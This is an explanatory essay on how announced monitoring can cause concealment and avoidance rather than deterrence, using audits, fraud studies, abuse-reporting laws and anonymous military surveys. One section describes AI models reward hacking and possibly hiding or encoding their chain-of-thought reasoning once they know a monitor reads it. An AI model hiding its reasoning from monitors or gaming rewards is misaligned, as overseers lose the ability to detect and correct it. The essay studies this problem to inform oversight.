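# Does announcing that someone is being watched make them hide?

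## Deterrence and concealment, and how to tell them apart

Announced monitoring is monitoring that the watched party knows about, whether from being told, reading about the practice, or learning from the consequences. Tax audits and speed cameras with warning signs are examples. In the last few years, AI companies have also begun reading their models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and the models can come to know about it. People who announce monitoring usually hope that behavior will improve, but it may just become harder to see.

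Suppose a company audits the expense claims of its 1,000 employees. In an ordinary year, 100 employees pad their claims, and the audit catches 80 of them. The company then tells all staff about the audit, and the next year it catches 30. The number caught could have fallen because fewer people padded their claims, or because the same 100 people kept padding them and learned to forge better receipts. In the second case, the managers might still conclude that the announcement worked.

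Employees who hear of the audit can respond in several ways, and a large workplace will probably contain some of each. Some stop padding because of the monitoring, so the behavior itself becomes rarer. This is deterrence. Others keep padding but hide it better, which is concealment. Others move the padding into supplier invoices, which the audit does not cover. This is avoidance, which means leaving the monitored setting so that nothing shows up there. And some employees who never padded anything stop claiming costs that the company owes them, for fear that an auditor will misread an honest claim. Lawyers and social scientists call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful behavior because they fear being watched or punished. In a milder version of this effect, penalties may lead innocent people to put extra effort into evidence that protects them from wrongful prosecution, as Sanchirico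 (2006) points out in *Detection Avoidance*, an article on the theory of law enforcement.

### What the count leaves open

A short formula shows the managers' difficulty:

observed rate = true rate × visibility

The true rate is how often the behavior happens, seen or unseen. Visibility is the share of true cases that the monitor detects. The observed rate is how often the monitor records the behavior, which, ignoring false alarms, is the true rate multiplied by visibility. Before the announcement, the company had a true rate of 10% and a visibility of 80%, so the observed rate was 8%, or 80 employees in 1,000. Afterwards the observed rate was 3%, which is consistent with any true rate and visibility whose product is 3%.

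| What happened | Padders | Visibility | Caught | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| After: some stopped, nobody hid better | 37.5 | 80% | 30 | 7.5 |
| After: nobody stopped, padders hid better | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| After: some stopped, the rest hid better | 60 | 50% | 30 | 30 |

(The half person is an average over several years.) The audit's files look the same in all three of the later cases, but the company's position is very different in each. If deterrence alone explains the drop in the number caught, padding fell by more than 60%. If concealment alone explains it, padding did not fall at all, and the company now misses 50 people it used to catch. In the mixed case, padding fell by 40%, but the number of padders who get away with it rose from 20 to 30. Another year of auditing would not help tell these cases apart, because it would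 produce another product of the same two unknown numbers.

Avoidance makes matters worse because, within the monitored setting, it looks exactly like deterrence. Suppose 62.5 of the 100 padders switch to padding supplier invoices. The audit then catches 80% of the remaining 37.5 and reports 30, the same number it would report if the others had stopped padding. Only a count of padding across the whole company would show that the true rate is still 10% and that overall visibility has dropped to 30%. The formula does not include chilling effects at all. To find one, the company would have to count honest claims, which nobody considers part of the audit.

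Sanchirico gives a reason to expect the mixed case to be common. Under what he calls the detection avoidance principle, a penalty discourages a violation but encourages those who still commit it to spend more on not getting caught. A longer sentence for securities fraud should therefore reduce fraud and make the remaining fraud better hidden. Punishing the cover-up as well doesn't solve the problem, because a penalty for destroying documents gives offenders a reason to destroy fewer of them and to hide the destruction more carefully. This argument from incentives predicts the direction of both effects but not their relative size, which has to be found case by case.

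### A second measure

To separate the two unknowns, the company needs a second measure that the employees are not reacting to, so that it can check what the audit missed. It might pick 200 employees at random and ask hotels for their own records of those employees' stays, without telling anyone. If 12 of the 200 padded their claims, the estimate for the whole company is 60 padders, and since the audit caught 30, visibility was 50%. This estimate is rough, because chance could easily produce 12 padders in such a sample if the true number were 45 or 90. A careful company would therefore check more people. The method works only as long as the employees do not know that the company is checking hotel records.

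In England and Wales, the police count the offences they record, while the ONS, the UK's statistics office, interviews people about crimes they have suffered in the past year. The ONS user guide explains that the survey therefore includes crimes that nobody reported to the police or that the police did not record. Police figures for violence rose steeply after 2015 even though the true rate fell, mainly because better recording made more of the violence visible. The survey estimate fell from 1.5 million incidents in the year to March 2016 to 939,000 in the year to June 2026. The survey also has gaps, since it leaves out people in prisons and care homes and understates domestic violence, which victims may not disclose to an interviewer.

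Sometimes an accident supplies the second measure. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, set out to estimate how much fraud at large US companies never comes to light. They write the formula in terms of probability:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught | fraud)

Anyone can observe the numerator, but the denominator has to be estimated. It is visibility, the chance that a fraud gets caught if there is one. The three economists estimated it using the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen after the 2001 scandal at the energy company Enron. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed companies, and its former clients suddenly faced new auditors and a suspicious press.

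If we assume that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, then dividing the observed fraud rate at the other companies by the rate at the former clients gives *v*/*w*, where *v* is the share of fraud that came to light at the other companies and *w* is the share at the former clients. Because *w* cannot exceed 1, the ratio is at least *v* and sets an upper limit on the share of fraud that comes to light in normal times. The best estimate of the ratio was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means that about two-thirds of frauds, or more, go undetected. Different definitions of fraud gave ratios between 0.29 and 0.52.

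The weak point is the assumption of equal fraud rates, which earlier comparisons of Andersen with its rivals support but cannot prove. The timing is stronger evidence, because Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001. No company could have foreseen the scrutiny by then, so deterrence cannot have changed the number of those frauds.

### Knowledge, fear and punishment by the monitor's signal

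Discussions of monitoring often conflate knowing that a monitor exists, fearing the consequences of detection, and being punished when the monitor's own signal triggers it. These can occur separately, and they affect behavior in different ways.

People sometimes act differently merely because they know someone is studying them. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone factory near Chicago where output rose among closely supervised workers in studies between 1924 and 1933. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found some evidence of it in most of 19 studies, but could determine little about its size or the conditions that produce it. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath, Kulas and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies that used cameras and found that about 15% of participants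 reported having changed their behavior, which suggests that most people can tolerate a camera that poses no threat to them.

Fearing consequences is different from knowing that one is being watched. An employee has little reason to forge a receipt if he expects a friendly reminder, but a strong reason if he expects dismissal, even if the company has never dismissed anybody. Outside research, announcements of monitoring usually also make people fear consequences, as Maryland's reporting law of 1988–89 did. Patients stopped disclosing after that law.

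Punishing people based on what a monitor flags can change their behavior even if they neither know about the monitor nor fear it. Imagine that the company's software docks an employee's pay whenever it flags a claim, and that nobody has explained the changes in pay. Over the years, employees will drift toward the kinds of claim that don't reduce their pay. These include honest claims, but also padded claims that the software misses, because the penalty depends on the flag and not on the padding. The more the company uses flags to punish, the less it can learn from them. For AI models, the counterpart is training against a monitor that reads their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, lists direct training pressure on a model's reasoning as one threat to monitoring. It treats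 whether a model that merely knows of the monitor will hide its thinking as a separate, open question.

### AI models that write out their reasoning

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots are language models. A model connected to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment can also carry out tasks, and people then usually call it an agent. Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. It can run to many pages, and users often see only a summary or nothing.

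Models acquire this habit largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring program grades the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. In the simplest version, the grade depends only on the result, such as whether code passes its tests. If a test is flawed, the model can get a high score by exploiting the flaw instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

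A reasoning monitor is a program, usually another AI model, that reads a chain of thought and flags signs of misconduct. It works better than one might expect because models that cheat often write as much in plain English, such as "Let's hack" (an example from Korbak and colleagues). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) offers an explanation based on how these models are trained. Developers train a chatbot's answers to look helpful and harmless, so the answers are poor evidence of anything else. But if the developer scores only the result, training doesn't penalize anything the model writes in its reasoning, and it favors whatever reasoning helps produce that result.

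Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought can be informative. The model may need to write down its reasoning to do the task, or it may tend to write it down even when it doesn't need to.

Language models need to write out long reasoning because of the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. To produce one token, a transformer passes information up through a fixed number of layers, and nothing can travel back down. A late result can reach an early layer only if the model writes it out as text, which it then reads when it produces the next token. Reasoning with more steps than one pass allows must therefore go through the chain of thought, much as most people need paper for long multiplication. This guarantees that some of the reasoning is written down, but not that people can understand it or that it includes the incriminating part.

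On easier tasks, the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning but usually does anyway. A monitor that relies on this tendency can still catch a good deal, but the tendency isn't guaranteed to last, and Korbak and colleagues warn that a model aware of the monitor might override it. Announcements therefore threaten what a model tends to disclose much more directly than what it needs to write, because a model that has to write out its reasoning can hide it only by failing the task or inventing a code.

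For a reasoning monitor, researchers call visibility "monitorability" when they also count how well the monitor avoids false alarms. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines it as a monitor's ability to predict accurately some property of a model's behavior, such as whether it is harmful. Measuring this also requires a second measure of the behavior, which researchers can build for AI models. In one experiment, the model gets a programming task that has no honest solution. If its code passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, whatever its chain of thought contains, so the researchers can check how often the monitor detected the cheating.

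Guan and colleagues also needed a score that doesn't change when only the true rate of cheating changes. A monitor might catch 99% of cheating and wrongly flag 1% of honest attempts. Its F1 score, a common measure for such classifiers, would be 0.99 if half of all attempts were cheating, but about 0.66 if one in a hundred were. They instead multiply the share of cheating the monitor catches by the share of honest attempts it doesn't flag, which gives 0.98 in both cases.

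Monitoring has recently become harder by this kind of measure. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported growing difficulties with their newest models. The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The safety document released with it, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attributes the decline mostly to shorter and less informative chains of thought, and to a model that seems both less prone to write out its reasoning and less reliant on doing so. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this reliance directly by having the model solve competition mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. Astra's time horizon, the length of problem it solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6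 Sol. The institute adds that some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure.

The same release contains a real case of the expense-claim problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks. OpenAI considers Astra the better-behaved model and has other tests that support this. The lower flag count could not establish it alone, because Astra is also harder to monitor.

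## Maryland's 1988–89 reporting law and patients who stopped disclosing

In the expense-claim example, the number of people caught fell from 80 to 30 after the announcement. At a psychiatric clinic in Baltimore, two comparable counts fell to zero after Maryland changed its child abuse reporting law.

Mandatory reporting laws require members of certain professions to tell the authorities when they suspect abuse. Every US state introduced such a law after doctors drew attention to battered children in the 1960s, as Appelbaum (1999) recounts in *Child Abuse Reporting Laws*. Legislators began with medical staff and later added teachers, social workers and, in Massachusetts, firefighters. These professionals must report a reasonable suspicion, often within 48 hours, and leave the investigation to a child protection agency. Most states can fine or prosecute those who fail to report, though prosecutions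 are rare.

Maryland's first law, passed in 1964, applied to suspicions that arose when a psychiatrist examined or interviewed a child. An adult who admitted abusing a child could still count on his psychiatrist to keep that confidential. In 1988, the legislature extended the duty to abuse that patients said they had committed while in treatment. In 1989, it added abuse from before treatment, including any that a new patient disclosed at his first assessment. Fred Berlin, a psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins University, describes these steps in Psychiatric Times' *Mandatory Reporting of Suspected Child Abuse* (2014). Clinicians now also had to tell patients about the duty when asking for their consent to treatment, so patients learned of the monitoring from the people who would report them.

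### What the clinic recorded

The Johns Hopkins Sexual Disorders Clinic recorded adults who referred themselves for treatment and possible abuse that patients disclosed. Berlin, Malin and Dean published the figures in 1991 in *Effects of statutes requiring psychiatrists to report suspected sexual abuse of children*, and the national press soon reported them, including the Los Angeles Times in *Effectiveness of Making Therapists Report All Child Abuse Questioned*. Patients' disclosures of abuse they had committed while in treatment fell from about 21 a year to zero after the 1988 amendment. Over ten years, 73 men unknown to the police had referred themselves to the clinic, about seven a year, but none did after the 1989 amendment. Because patients had stopped disclosing abuse, no additional abused children were identified through such disclosures.

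Berlin and his colleagues counted concealment, where a patient stays in treatment but no longer mentions a relapse, separately from avoidance, where a man never makes an appointment. Readers can therefore consider whether deterrence could instead explain the drop in disclosures, and do the same for the drop in appointments.

Deterrence could explain part of the drop among patients in treatment. A relapse might now lead to prison, and some men may have held back for that reason. But for deterrence to explain the whole drop, relapses that had come to light 21 times a year would have had to stop entirely and at once. Staying silent is much easier than stopping, so concealment probably accounts for a good deal of the drop. Some patients who relapsed may also have quit the clinic.

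Deterrence cannot explain why men stopped referring themselves, at least at first, because a law passed in 1989 could not prevent abuse committed in 1985. Dyck and colleagues similarly reasoned that no company could have been deterred from a fraud it had already begun. In the year after the law passed, Maryland must have had about as many men with past abuse to disclose as before, but they no longer came to the clinic to disclose it.

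None of this shows whether abuse in Maryland rose or fell. If visibility is zero, the observed rate is zero whatever the true rate is. The legislature had wanted the state to learn what psychiatrists knew, but patients stopped telling the psychiatrists. Surveys that ask people whether they were abused as children could in principle supply a second measure. *Mandated or Voluntary Treatment of Men Who Committed Child Sexual Abuse* cites a pooled analysis in which 12.7% of people reported such abuse when asked, against 0.4% in studies based on professionals' reports and observations, although differences in method may explain some of the gap. But even a good survey could hardly detect what a few dozen men did in a whole state.

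Berlin believes that children lost protection when patients stopped disclosing, because clinicians had used the disclosures to intervene early. Whether he is right depends on whether the treatment worked, and the clinic's counts don't measure that.

### How far to trust the figures

The numbers are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If men had kept referring themselves at random at a steady rate of 7.3 a year, a year with no referrals would occur about once in 1,500 years. A more serious problem is that the figures come from one clinic, with no comparison clinic in a state where the law didn't change. The amendments caused a public controversy in Maryland, and the publicity may have frightened patients more than the duty itself would have. But Berlin wrote in Psychiatric Times 25 years later that both counts had stayed close to zero, long after any publicity must have faded, though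 he gave no annual figures.

Berlin also openly opposed the law. He told the Los Angeles Times that such laws do little to protect children if they stop abusers from identifying themselves. A drop in the disclosures the clinicians counted could partly reflect their own behavior. A psychiatrist who dislikes the duty to report can ask fewer questions about relapses, and Berlin notes that some psychiatrists tell patients not to reveal anything they would have to report.

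*Therapist Thwarts Child Abuse Reporting Law* (Peters, 1991), an article in a prosecutors' journal, went further and accused a prominent Maryland psychiatrist, whom its abstract does not name, of deliberately circumventing the law. The psychiatrist had written a memorandum to patients and prospective patients, advising those who had molested children to consult a lawyer first. The lawyer could then refer them to the clinic for an evaluation, and attorney–client privilege would protect what they disclosed there. If men reached the Johns Hopkins clinic this way, they would have avoided the reporting duty while still getting treatment. They would also no longer have counted as self-referrals, so part of the fall from seven to zero could reflect a change in how patients were classified.

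The fall of both counts to zero, and its timing, make it hard to believe that the law had no effect. The size of the effect elsewhere is much less certain, because other clinics may have explained the duty to report differently or treated patients with less to lose.

### The case for a duty to report

A psychiatrist can come to suspect abuse through a child, a worried third party such as the child's mother, or the abuser. Only the last depends on the abuser's candor. Maryland had required reports based on interviews with children since 1964, and the clinic's figures contain no evidence that these reports became less useful. Berlin acknowledges that mandatory reporting has done a great deal of good and has helped many child victims get treatment.

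Supporters of the wider duty can also question how much protection was lost when patients stopped disclosing. Before 1988, a disclosure to a psychiatrist protected a child only if the treatment worked, since nobody outside the clinic heard of it. Virginia Weisz, a lawyer who taught mental health professionals about reporting, told the Los Angeles Times that psychiatrists tend to see matters from their client's side and forget their responsibility to victims. She wanted the authorities to count an abuser's decision to seek therapy in his favor. One reason to require reports on mere suspicion is that therapists are badly placed to find out whether abuse has happened, and child protection agencies exist to do so.

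In practice, many professionals decide for themselves whether to report suspected abuse. Across 12 studies that Appelbaum cites, an average of 40% of psychologists admitted failing to report at least one suspected case. Many doubted that a report would help the child, or feared that it would end the treatment. Appelbaum therefore favors considering changes to the law, such as letting therapists who treat abusers decide whether to report, while keeping the duty for everyone else. That would preserve reports that don't depend on a confession, but it would rely on therapists to recognize when a child is in danger.

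### Evidence from other reporting duties

Therapists in many US states must also act when a patient threatens somebody. This duty began with *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1974, the court held that therapists must warn people whom their patients foreseeably endanger. In 1976, it widened this to a duty to protect them, which a therapist could also meet by calling the police or hospitalizing the patient (*Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*).

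States adopted different versions of the duty to warn at different times. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) used this variation to estimate the effect on homicide, comparing each state with itself over time so that lasting differences between states cancel out. He found that a mandatory duty to warn raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%. This could happen because patients avoid treatment or keep violent thoughts to themselves, or because therapists avoid dangerous patients or explain the law so clearly that patients know what not to mention.

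This is stronger evidence than Maryland's in that it compares many states and measures an outcome that doesn't depend on what patients tell a therapist. But Edwards did not observe whether patients disclosed less, and a 5% rise in all homicides is surprisingly large for a duty that directly concerns only threats made in therapy. His estimate also changed a good deal as he revised the work. In the abstract of his 2010 working paper, which Behar (2010) reposted in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*, he put the rise at 9.5%.

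Some states also require clinicians to report injuries from domestic violence, where the patient is the victim. California introduced such a duty in 1994, and reports to the police did not increase in the next two years, according to Relias Media's *Domestic violence reporting laws*. The researchers suggested that victims were avoiding care because they feared the police would arrest their partners. Doctors ignoring the law could also explain why reports did not increase.

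Victims disagree about these laws. HealthDay's *Abused Women Oppose Reporting Laws* reports a survey by the physician Michael Rodriguez in which about 44% of women whose partners had abused them in the past year opposed mandatory reporting, while 70% of women who had not suffered abuse supported it. In a 2001 statement from his university, UCSF, Rodriguez said that fear of more violence, or of losing control over what happens next, may lead some patients to avoid clinicians. But patients who oppose a law may still seek care. In a Colorado survey of 577 patients in emergency departments and a clinic, 12% said the state's law would make them less likely to seek care for an injury from abuse, and 27% said more likely.

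There is less evidence on adolescents. Indian law requires anyone who suspects sexual abuse of a child to report it. In *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion*, an opinion article with no new data, John, Mani and Jose (2026) argue that teenagers avoid counseling and sexual health services as a result. Since 2015, health professionals in England and Wales have had to tell the police about female genital mutilation in girls under 18. Dixon, Duddy and colleagues (2021) drew on 124 documents for *Conversations about FGM in primary care* and concluded that researchers still needed to evaluate how the duty affects consultations between doctors and patients.

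The best evidence that a reporting duty sometimes doesn't deter people comes from HIV testing. In the 1990s, many US states began requiring the names of people with HIV to be reported to the health department. Six states counted the tests at publicly funded sites for a year before and a year after the change. The total didn't fall more than the earlier trend predicted in any of these states, and it rose by between 16% and 63% in four of them. Testing did fall in some groups, including by 34% among people in Michigan who injected drugs. In New York, testing also held steady after a similar law, and few of the 761 high-risk people interviewed there gave named reporting as a reason for avoiding a test.

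One explanation is that few people knew about the rule. CDC's *HIV Testing Among Populations at Risk for HIV Infection*, a nine-state survey by the US public health agency, found that only 19% of respondents in states with named reporting knew their state's policy. When interviewers described the possible rules, 72% said they would take a test if results were not reported, and 61% if results were reported by name, assuming that no anonymous test was available. Eight of the nine states actually offered one. Maryland's psychiatrists, by contrast, told each patient about the duty to report, and a report could lead to a criminal case. The HIV figures therefore mostly concern a rule that people hadn't heard of or could avoid by testing anonymously.

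People can also delay testing without changing the total number of tests. The ACLU, a US civil liberties organization, pointed to a survey in which people who tested positive in states with named reporting had an average CD4 count of 225, compared with 304 in other states. HIV destroys CD4 immune cells, so a lower count suggests a later test. Differences in access to care between the states could also explain the gap.

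### Silence without a reporting duty

Patients also hide things that nobody would report to the police. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) reports an online survey of 4,510 US adults about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault. Of those who had experienced at least one of these, 47.5% in one sample and 40.0% in the other, whose participants were older, had kept at least one from a clinician.

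People cited embarrassment for about seven in ten of the things they had withheld, and a wish to avoid judgment or a lecture for more than half. In more than half of cases they did not want the information in their medical record, which is closer to a fear of monitoring. The samples did not represent the whole US population, and the respondents were in danger themselves rather than people who had harmed others. Still, the figures suggest that the Johns Hopkins clinic did not hear about every relapse, even before 1988. The law can explain a change in disclosure, but patients would withhold a lot without it.

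The same seems true of people with a sexual interest in children. Psychiatric Times cites an anonymous internet survey of 193 of them, most of whom had never sought treatment. Their reasons included fear that a therapist would misunderstand their feelings (85%) and fear that the therapist would not keep them confidential (57%). Some feared a report even though they had never abused a child. The duty to report has a chilling effect when this fear keeps people who have done nothing illegal out of treatment. The fear has some basis. *Primary Health Professionals' Beliefs, Experiences, and Willingness to Treat Minor-Attracted Persons* (2022) described to UK health professionals a fictional patient who had these feelings and worked in a school. On average, the professionals leaned toward telling the police, although the description contained no evidence of an offense.

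### Germany's program without a reporting duty

Germany chose the opposite policy. In 2005, the Charité hospital in Berlin began offering confidential treatment to people with a sexual interest in children, whether or not they had committed abuse, and advertised it with the slogan "Kein Täter werden" ("Don't become an offender"). The program is called the Prevention Project Dunkelfeld. "Dunkelfeld" ("dark field") is the German term for crimes that never reach official records. Beier, Nentzl and colleagues (2024) describe the program in *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse and the Use of Child Sexual Abuse Materials*. Applicants use a numeric code instead of their names, and those under criminal investigation cannot take part. Treatment is mainly weekly group therapy that teaches patients to control their behavior, and some patients also receive medication.

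German law protects the confidentiality of past offenses, and therapists may break confidentiality only when there is an acute danger of a serious crime. The Charité assessed 1,006 people between 2005 and 2016. Maryland's clinic attracted about seven self-referred men a year before the reporting duty and none after it, but it served a much smaller population and did not advertise nationally.

The German program grew into a network with 13 sites. According to a paper from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, public health insurers have paid €5 million a year for it since 2017, but this funding was due to end in December 2025, before the official evaluation was complete. In August 2026, Hamburg's Christian Democrats called for more treatment places in the city because of long waiting lists, according to n-tv's *CDU fordert mehr Therapieplätze für Pädophile* (2026).

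It is much less clear whether the treatment prevents abuse. One to eleven years after therapy, Beier and his colleagues followed up 56 of 110 eligible men. Of those who had previously abused a child, 7.7%, or two of 26, said they had done so again. Of those who had previously used images of abuse, 89.1% had used them again, although the images were less severe. The study had no untreated comparison group, and nearly half of the eligible men did not take part.

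Confidentiality also makes the program harder to check. König (2025), in *The German 'Dunkelfeld' Approach*, notes that evaluators cannot look up the criminal records of anonymous patients and must rely on what those patients say. He says the treatment might make some low-risk men worse, but concedes that the data can't settle this. Replying in *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse in the 'Dunkelfeld'*, Beier, von Heyden and colleagues (2025) argue that criminal records would miss most of the offending anyway. The men in the follow-up had no official reoffenses for child abuse, but they admitted to offenses that no court knew about.

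Patients reveal more than the police know when they can speak safely, but nobody can tell how much they still leave out. There is reason to think they leave out more where reporting is mandatory. *A Feasibility Study of a Canadian Child Sexual Abuse Perpetration Prevention Program* (2026) warns that its figures for contact offenses (sexual abuse in person, not the use of images) are probably too low because clients worried about mandatory reporting.

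The official German evaluation includes a randomized trial, which should give a fairer test of the treatment. Its main outcomes include the men's own reports of offending. If treated and untreated men hide the same share of their offenses, the comparison will still be sound. But therapy could look less effective than it is if it makes men more willing to admit offenses, or more effective if it teaches them which answers their therapists hope to hear.

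## Named and anonymous health screening of soldiers and pilots

Nobody knows how many relapses patients in Baltimore kept to themselves after Maryland's reporting law. It is easier to estimate what soldiers leave off a health form, because researchers can put the same questions to similar soldiers without asking for their names. Both groups should be about equally ill, so the true rate cancels out:

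named rate / anonymous rate = named visibility / anonymous visibility

This comparison also rules out deterrence, because putting a soldier's name on a form may lead him to hide his nightmares but will not stop him from having them. Like the ratio that Dyck and colleagues calculated for fraud, this ratio sets an upper limit on visibility, in this case the share of cases that the named form reveals, provided that the anonymous answers contain no false alarms.

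### A US infantry brigade

US soldiers returning from Iraq or Afghanistan had to answer questions about depression, suicidal thoughts and posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD) on a form called the Post-Deployment Health Assessment. The form carried their names, and the military used it to decide whom to refer for treatment. Warner and colleagues (2011) studied an infantry brigade whose 3,502 soldiers went through this screening in 2008. They invited 2,500 of the soldiers to take an anonymous survey with the same screening questions at the same time, and 1,712 did.

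Soldiers reported depression, PTSD, suicidal thoughts and an interest in receiving care two to four times as often on the anonymous survey as on the official form. The official form therefore identified at most 25% to 50% of the soldiers affected, depending on the problem. Some soldiers who wanted treatment did not say so on the official form, even though it was meant to arrange treatment.

Of the 2,500 invited soldiers, 788 did not take part, and those with symptoms may have been more willing to answer. But assuming the 2,500 were typical of the brigade, the anonymous rates would still be about 1.4 to 2.7 times the official ones even if none of the 788 had any problem. There was also a gap among medical staff at a San Diego naval hospital who had returned from deployment: 15.7% of 102 met the broad criteria for PTSD on an anonymous survey, compared with 7.8% of 408 in the named screening.

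Of the soldiers in the brigade who screened positive for depression or PTSD, 20.3% said they were uncomfortable answering the official form honestly. If the form missed at least half of the cases, this discomfort can explain at most about two-fifths of the missed cases. The other soldiers may have had more ordinary reasons, such as wanting to finish the paperwork and go home. The anonymous survey yields only totals, so nobody can identify the soldiers who answered the two forms differently, ask them why, or offer them help.

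### British personnel in Iraq

In *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (2012), Fear, Seddon and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment. In January and February 2009, they visited British bases in Iraq, where commanders assembled the available personnel. The team alternately handed out two versions of a questionnaire, one anonymous and the other asking for the respondent's name, date of birth, service number and addresses. Of the 612 people they approached, 611 completed it, so refusals could hardly distort the result.

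The British team promised both groups that commanders would not see individual answers and that nobody would be referred for care. Respondents sealed their questionnaires in envelopes, and the team stored names separately from answers. To the extent that people believed the promise of confidentiality, the British comparison came close to testing the effect of a name alone. The American form combined a name with an official record and possible consequences.

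| | Named (296 people) | Anonymous (315 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| PTSD symptoms just below that threshold | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| Symptoms of common mental disorders | 18.1% | 22.9% |
| Agreed that seeking help "would be too embarrassing" | 32.5% | 41.6% |
| Agreed that "I would be seen as weak" | 34.2% | 46.6% |
| Agreed that "it would affect my career" | 41.1% | 41.8% |

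The apparently large difference in probable PTSD is based on five cases in the named group and 15 in the anonymous group. The odds ratio was 3.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 8.61. Because PTSD was rare in both groups, this interval means the named form could have picked up between about a ninth and nine-tenths as many cases as the anonymous form. If two of the 15 had scored below the threshold, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

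Fear and her colleagues also tested many differences without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely. Only three of the 11 statements about stigma and barriers to care showed a significant difference. The difference in common mental disorders, such as depression and anxiety, was in the same direction but not significant. However, the anonymous group reported more of all three kinds of PTSD symptom, which would be a surprising coincidence if names had no effect, though less surprising than three independent results because the three kinds are closely related.

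Alternating the forms, unlike assigning them at random, lets people see who will get which form and swap places. The team watched and saw no swapping. The groups were similar in age, rank and combat experience, although the named group had a somewhat larger share of Army soldiers. In the anonymous group, 16 people did not give their sex, while everyone in the named group did, which suggests that some respondents cared about staying anonymous. They may have worried that their sex would help identify them on a small base.

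The researchers considered whether people exaggerate when nobody can trace their answers, but thought underreporting on the named form was more likely, because a soldier gains nothing by inventing symptoms on an anonymous questionnaire. Settling the question would require follow-up interviews or examinations.

The absolute gap in PTSD was only about three percentage points, which Fear and colleagues thought acceptable for research on British forces. Named forms let researchers track the same person for years. But PTSD was far more common in the US military, where estimates after deployment were 13% to 19%. If 150 of 1,000 soldiers had PTSD and the odds ratio were the same, screening with named forms would identify only about 54 of them.

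### Health forms and medical records

Medical records can be used to check each person's answers. The Army physician Remington Nevin did this in *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis* (2009), a study of 15,195 US service members deployed to Afghanistan in 2007. Before leaving, they had to complete a form that asked whether they had sought mental health care or counseling in the past year. Of the 465 people who had a form on file and a recorded diagnosis of a mental disorder in the year before deployment, only 224 (48.2%) had answered yes.

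Some of these soldiers had a motive to hide their diagnosis. Military policy disqualified people with psychotic or bipolar disorders from deployment, and soldiers with milder conditions might have worried about what their unit would think, especially since whole units often filled in the forms together. But a "no" on the form was not always a lie. Nevin notes that people with attention deficit disorder, about a sixth of those diagnosed, may not have regarded it as a mental health problem. The most common diagnosis was a depressed reaction to a stressful event, which a soldier might have attributed to a difficult few months. Someone whose commander had sent him to a clinic could truthfully say that he hadn't *sought* care. Nevin also counted diagnoses up to the day of deployment, but soldiers could complete the form as much as 90 days earlier, so a few may have answered before they were diagnosed.

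These explanations probably don't account for most of the gap. Even if a sixth of the 465 had attention deficit disorder and all of them answered no, that would still leave about 42% of the others who did not answer yes.

Other limits of the data make people look less candid than they were. The study covered only those who deployed, so it missed anyone who disclosed a serious condition and stayed home as a result. Such people would have raised the share who answered yes. The records also left out visits to chaplains and many private counselors. About 230 people without a recorded diagnosis said they had sought care. If all of them had, 65.6% of the people known to have received care, whether from the records or from their own answers, disclosed it. That figure is probably too high, because it leaves out anyone who saw a private counselor without a record of the visit and then answered no.

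Nevin recommended software that would search electronic medical records for recent diagnoses instead of relying on what people disclose. It would catch the 241 people who did not answer yes. But soldiers who knew about the search would have a reason to take their problems to a chaplain or a private therapist, and the software could not detect this avoidance because the military keeps no record of those visits.

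### Pilots and their medical certificates

Many airline pilots already avoid being monitored in this way. To fly, they need a medical certificate from an aviation medical examiner, a doctor authorized by the regulator. In Europe, they must renew it every year, and depression or anxiety can lead to its suspension. Regulators have a strong reason to ask about mental health. In March 2015, the copilot of a Germanwings flight deliberately crashed it in the French Alps, killing everyone on board. He had suffered from severe depression for several weeks and had not told the airline.

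Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, analyzed 1,220 responses to their anonymous 2022 survey of members of the country's main pilots' union. Of these pilots, 28.3% did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate, while 54.0% would report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that doing so would not affect their careers. Many pilots skipped these questions, and among those who answered, the shares were 36% and 78%.

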